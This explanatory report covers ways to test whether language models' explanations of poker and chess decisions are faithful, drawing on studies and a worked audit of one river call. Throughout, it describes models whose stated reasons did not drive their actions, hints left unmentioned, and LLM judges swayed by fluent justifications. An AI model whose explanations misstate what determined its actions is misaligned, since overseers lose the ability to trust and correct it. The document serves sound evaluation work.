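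An explanation can mislead a judge even if nobody intends it to. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques and found that, on average, they worked no better than a plain justification. The content of the explanation did matter, however. Judges accepted answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when given generic text with no specific support. Judges became stricter when the explanation was taken from a different question.

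Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions to the pattern. They rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) likewise found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that stronger judges could make some use of a model's reasoning as evidence. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, and even strong judges could be misled by reasoning that looked good.

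Confidence and length can also influence a verdict, by amounts that depend on the judge and its instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two competing answers more assertive raised the probability of a verdict in its favour by at most 0.02 with one judging prompt and by 0.04 to 0.11 with the baseline prompt. With a third prompt the increase was 0.08 to 0.14, apparently because that prompt's scoring criteria rewarded an authoritative tone. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version.

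Cai and colleagues' judges could at least compare an answer with the image. A judge grading a poker explanation without a solver's EVs has less to check it against, so the same leniency could distort its grades more.

### Errors that only an explanation reveals

Ignoring explanations altogether would also be a mistake, because some errors can't be seen from the actions alone. Provost and colleagues asked each model for one or two sentences of reasoning with every action, and discovered from these that models were misreading their cards.

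In one hand, GPT-4 held the king of spades and the four of hearts, and the shared cards included three fives. It wrote that the shared cards showed five of a kind, which is impossible with one deck, and that the pot would probably be split. In another hand, Claude Opus 4.5 held a nine and a seven, and the shared cards included one king. It described a pair of kings among the shared cards and decided to check. A check with a weak hand looks normal in a hand record and might well match a solver's choice. Only the explanation shows that the model misread the cards, a mistake that could lose it chips in a later hand.

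Human readers can also use explanations to spot errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with an AI's help, and one participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Participants also said they used the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). Both findings are self-reported, and the difference in use is modest.

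An error in an explanation doesn't prove that the action was bad. Claude Opus 4.5 once described a king and a nine of different suits as suited on the river, but the shared cards made a flush impossible for anyone, so the error could not have changed the value of its hand.

Explanations can also help a developer locate a fault. GPT-4o folded the king and ten just after writing that calling was optimal, so the fault may lie in the step from its conclusion to its answer. A developer who saw only the fold might attribute it to excessive caution and try to correct it with more examples of hands worth playing, which might not help.

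## Testing an explanation against the game and the action

An evaluator can ask four questions about an action and its explanation. Are the stated facts true? Do the reasons support the action? Did those reasons determine the action? Was the action good? The table shows four explanations Ben might give for calling Anna's bet in Kuhn poker. In each case, the answer to exactly one question is no.

| Ben's card and explanation | Facts true | Reasons support the call | Reasons determined the call | Good call |
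|---|---|---|---|---|
| King: "Anna must have the jack, so I call." She has the queen. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| King: "Anna bet last time too, so I call." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| King: "My king beats both other cards, so I call." Ben calls with every card. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Queen: "Two of Anna's last four bets were bluffs, so I call." She was unlucky to be caught, and hardly ever bluffs. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

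An evaluator can check most of an explanation's facts and its logic from the hand record alone. To find out what determined the action, the evaluator has to change something in the input and ask the AI again. The action's score is its EV loss, which does not depend on the explanation.

### Checking the facts

An explanation is easiest to compare with the hand record when the model states its claims in a fixed format. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play hold'em and write four labelled lines before each action, giving their chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule for choosing and the decision. The pot odds, stated as the chance of winning that a call needs to break even, can be calculated exactly. Wang's program estimated the chance of winning by running 500 simulations of each hand. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimates were within 15 percentage points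 of the simulated figure 69% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's were within that range 64% of the time.

A wrong estimate is harder to establish than a misread card, because the chance of winning depends on the opponent's range. For example, the king and ten that faced a third bet on the river would beat a random hand 86% of the time, but would beat the hands that opponent would bet only 20% of the time. An evaluator who calculated the chance against random cards would mark the correct answer, 20%, as a serious error. This might explain some of DeepSeek's larger misses, since its estimate was too low in four fifths of them. An evaluator who checks an estimate against a calculated chance of winning should therefore state the range she assumed.

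### Checking whether the action follows

A model can draw a conclusion that its reasons don't support, or take an action that contradicts its conclusion. Wang measured these two errors separately and found that the models rarely acted against their conclusions. Haiku's action contradicted its decision line 0.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did so 1.8%.

A cruder method, in which a program searched the models' free text for phrases such as "best to call" and used the last one it found, gave very different apparent contradiction rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked up actions that the model had mentioned but rejected. An evaluator should check how she extracted a model's stated action before reporting that the model acted against it.

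Haiku had more trouble getting from its reasons to a conclusion. Its prompt gave it a rule to copy out and apply: fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one hand Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, restated the rule, and called. It explained that the hand's "marginal strength" did not justify a raise.

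The call contradicts the rule but may still have been a good play, because the rule is far cruder than a solver's strategy. When there is no bet to call, for example, the pot odds are zero, so the rule is to raise with any hand that wins more than 5% of the time. Wang counted 218 errors in which Haiku's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule, and in 99.5% of them it was too cautious by the rule's standard. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so it could often follow the rule but had been overriding it with its own assessment of the hand. An evaluator can therefore fault the explanation for giving a rule that the model did not use.

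A stated belief about the opponent's cards can also imply an action. Across the five games that Kingston and colleagues tested, the models chose a best response to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. On average, the beliefs were also further from the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent than if the models had ignored everything the opponent did. Some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may arise because the prompt that asked for a belief described an unexploitable opponent, while the prompt that asked for an action didn't describe the opponent.

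### Explanations written before the action

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to six language models playing no-limit hold'em against one another and five simple programs. Before each action, a model wrote one or two sentences of explanation and filled in a form with its rating of its hand (weak, medium or strong), how much risk it was taking, and its goal, such as bluffing or minimising its loss. It also kept a profile of each opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits such as aggressiveness, and updated the profile after every hand.

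Asking for the explanation before the action prevents a model from producing a justification after it has acted. The model may still select an action before it starts writing the explanation.

Language models then judged the explanations using the cards, the pot odds, an estimate of the hand's strength and the action. They were told to flag an explanation as rationalised if it contradicted the game or the action, gave implausible reasons, or left out an important belief. A program also checked each decision against fixed rules. The table shows the share that the models and the program each flagged as rationalised.

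| Stage | Decisions | Flagged by judges | Flagged by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The share of decisions the judges flagged doubled on the flop, when the first shared cards appear, then hardly changed. High-risk actions explain little of the increase. The judges flagged 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of the rest, but high-risk actions rose only from 9% of decisions before the flop to 17% on the river, which would add about 3 percentage points to the overall rate. More complicated hands probably produce worse explanations, but they are also harder to judge. The judges' scores agreed less with a rule-based check in later rounds, so some of the extra flags may be the judges' mistakes.

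Each judge's faithfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.39 with a strict rule-based check of pot odds, stack sizes and raise sizes. With a looser set of rules, the correlation for the judges together was 0.78. Neither check is ground truth. The strict one uses only the action, so it would mark a faithful explanation of a bad raise as unfaithful. The looser one flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that it partly measured the quality of the bet instead of the faithfulness of the explanation.

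The judges also could not see what had caused an action. They could tell only whether an explanation fitted the hand, so their flags can be used to answer just the questions about facts and logic. A model would pass if its reasons were true and sensible but did not influence its choice.

### Changing a belief and asking again

To test whether a belief influenced an action, an evaluator can change the belief and see whether the action changes as it should. Wang and colleagues altered one score in a model's opponent profiles, such as changing an aggressiveness score from 0.50 to 0.92 or 0.08, and left the rest of the prompt alone. About 26% of actions changed, and Wang and colleagues report that nearly 90% of cases were consistent with the expected direction. They conclude that the beliefs causally affected play.

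The study's own control runs, which repeated the decisions with the aggressiveness scores unchanged, weaken this conclusion. Averaged over the six models, 24.6% of actions in these runs differed from the original ones, compared with 25.3% when the scores had changed. Nearly all of the apparent effect was the models' ordinary inconsistency.

The evidence on direction is no stronger. Qwen3-32B raised 4.2 percentage points more often when its opponents' aggressiveness scores went up, and 3.8 points more often when those scores went down. If the scores had controlled its raises, the two changes should have had opposite signs. The figure of nearly 90% would also be weak evidence if it counts unchanged actions as consistent. With 26% of actions changing, half of them in the wrong direction, it would still be 87%.

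A sounder test asks the same question many times with the original belief and many times with the altered one, then compares how often the model takes each action:

effect of the belief = frequency with the altered belief − frequency with the original belief

The evaluator should predict the sign of this effect, and ideally its rough size, before running the test.

Even a large effect does not show that a model uses a belief on its own, because the model may respond to the belief only when it is in the prompt. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or habits, from the internal activity of three open-weight language models as they played. In four comparisons out of five, these predictions were more accurate than what the language models said when asked. The language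 models also made poor use of this internal information, since acting on the predictions in simple repeated games would have earned more than their own play about 95% of the time.

Sobotka and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity towards a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved play towards what that belief implied in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model in a larger version of Kuhn poker, it did no better than chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not reliably improve them. An evaluator who edits the prompt is therefore testing how the model uses written information, which may differ from how it reached its original decision.

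### Predicting a chess move from its explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested explanations in chess, a game with no hidden information. Language models chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles with known solutions. Parfenova then masked every explicit mention of the chosen move and asked a model to identify the move being explained. If an explanation gives the real reasons for choosing one move over the others, the model should be able to identify that move.

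The table shows how often two models guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move at the first attempt, on 50 of the puzzles.

| What the reader saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 5% | 1% |
| Board and full explanation | 68% | 74% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7% | 2% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 1% | 1% |

Readers could identify the move from the full explanations mainly because the explanations named it. With the name masked, the explanations helped so little that the difference from showing the board alone could be due to chance. The readers may be partly responsible, since they often gave no usable move. When GPT-4.1-mini was the reader, it recovered its own move from 38–40% of masked explanations. But it may have picked the same move again from the board, and Parfenova did not run the board-only comparison for that model.

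Chess vocabulary was a poor sign of correctness. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was recoverable 55% of the time when its explanation used a typical theme such as promotion, and 26% of the time when it didn't. The move was correct about equally often in the two cases, at 14% and 11%.

Irrelevant explanations also made another model worse at finding the correct move. It ranked that move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the board, but in 26% after reading a short explanation written for a different position. To show that a model's text contained a reason, an edit to the text must therefore change the model's action in the way the reason implies, not merely change it.

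An evaluator could run the masking test in poker by removing words such as "call" and "fold". A poker player usually has only two or three kinds of action, so a reader would often guess right by luck. The comparison with a reader who sees only the hand would therefore matter even more.

### How faithful written reasoning is in recent models

Tests outside games suggest that a model's written reasoning is informative but incomplete. In one common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

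An evaluator can easily build a poker version by adding a line to the prompt saying that a well-known coach would fold. If the model then folds more often but its explanations mention only its weak kicker, they omit something that influenced its decisions. The order in which the prompt lists the actions can also serve as a hint, since Foster found that it could almost completely determine a model's choice in matching pennies.

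Faithfulness also depends on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible with TriEx, where the harder decisions had the worse explanations, because TriEx's judges measured whether the reasons fitted the hand, and a model can depend heavily on written reasoning that gets the cards or the odds wrong.

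The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then guesses its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

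score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they make decisions.

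Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These scores come from yes-or-no questions about people and moral choices, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not measure how faithfully the best current models explain their poker decisions. But the method would transfer well to poker. An evaluator could change the bet size or one card and see whether the explanation of the first decision helps a reader predict the model's decision in the changed hand.

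### Auditing one call

Suppose an evaluator audits the river call with the king and ten, which risks 20 big blinds to win 60. The opponent is a program, so she can look up its strategy, but the model cannot. Before acting, the model records these claims:

- Hand: a pair of kings, the highest pair possible with these shared cards
- Chance of winning needed to call: 25%
- Estimated chance of winning: 35%
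- Main reason: the flush draws missed, so the opponent has many bluffs
- Decision: call

She starts with the facts, using a program to confirm the pair, the missing third heart and the 25%. In the opponent's strategy, only 6 of the 30 hands it bets this way are bluffs, so the true chance of winning is 20% and the estimate of 35% is wrong. It was still a reasonable guess, because the model had access to the cards behind 12 of this opponent's earlier river bets, and 3 were bluffs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 53%. She records the estimate as false but consistent with the evidence the model had.

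The logic is sound, because a 35% chance of winning would justify a call that needs 25%. The action also matches the decision line.

To test whether the stated reason determined the call, she asks about the hand 100 times in new conversations, then 100 times after each of three changes.

| Version of the prompt | Calls expected if the reason is faithful | Calls observed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Most | 90 |
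| The six of hearts becomes the six of diamonds, so no flush draw was possible | Far fewer | 87 |
| The prompt states that this opponent never bluffs on the river | Almost none | 84 |
| The list of legal actions puts "fold" before "call" | No change | 41 |

The explanation fails this test. With 100 replies per version, a difference of 6 calls is well within the margin of error. The model called about as often when its main reason was false, and even when the prompt ruled out bluffs. Reordering the list more than halved its calls, although the order has nothing to do with poker.

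She scores the action without using the explanation. Against this opponent, the call wins 20% of the time and has an EV loss of 4 big blinds. In a simple model of this river bet, an equilibrium opponent would bluff about a quarter of the time, and the call would break even. She had said before the audit that she would score against the actual opponent, so she reports the 4 big blinds and adds that the call is not clearly an EV mistake.

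| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Are the facts true? | Yes, except for the estimated chance of winning |
| Do the reasons support the action? | Yes |
| Did the reasons determine the action? | No sign that they did, and the order of the options had a large effect |
| Was the action good? | No, it lost 4 big blinds on average against this opponent |

She keeps these verdicts separate because valid logic does not make up for lost chips. The explanation would have been just as unfaithful even if the opponent had bluffed often enough to make the call profitable.
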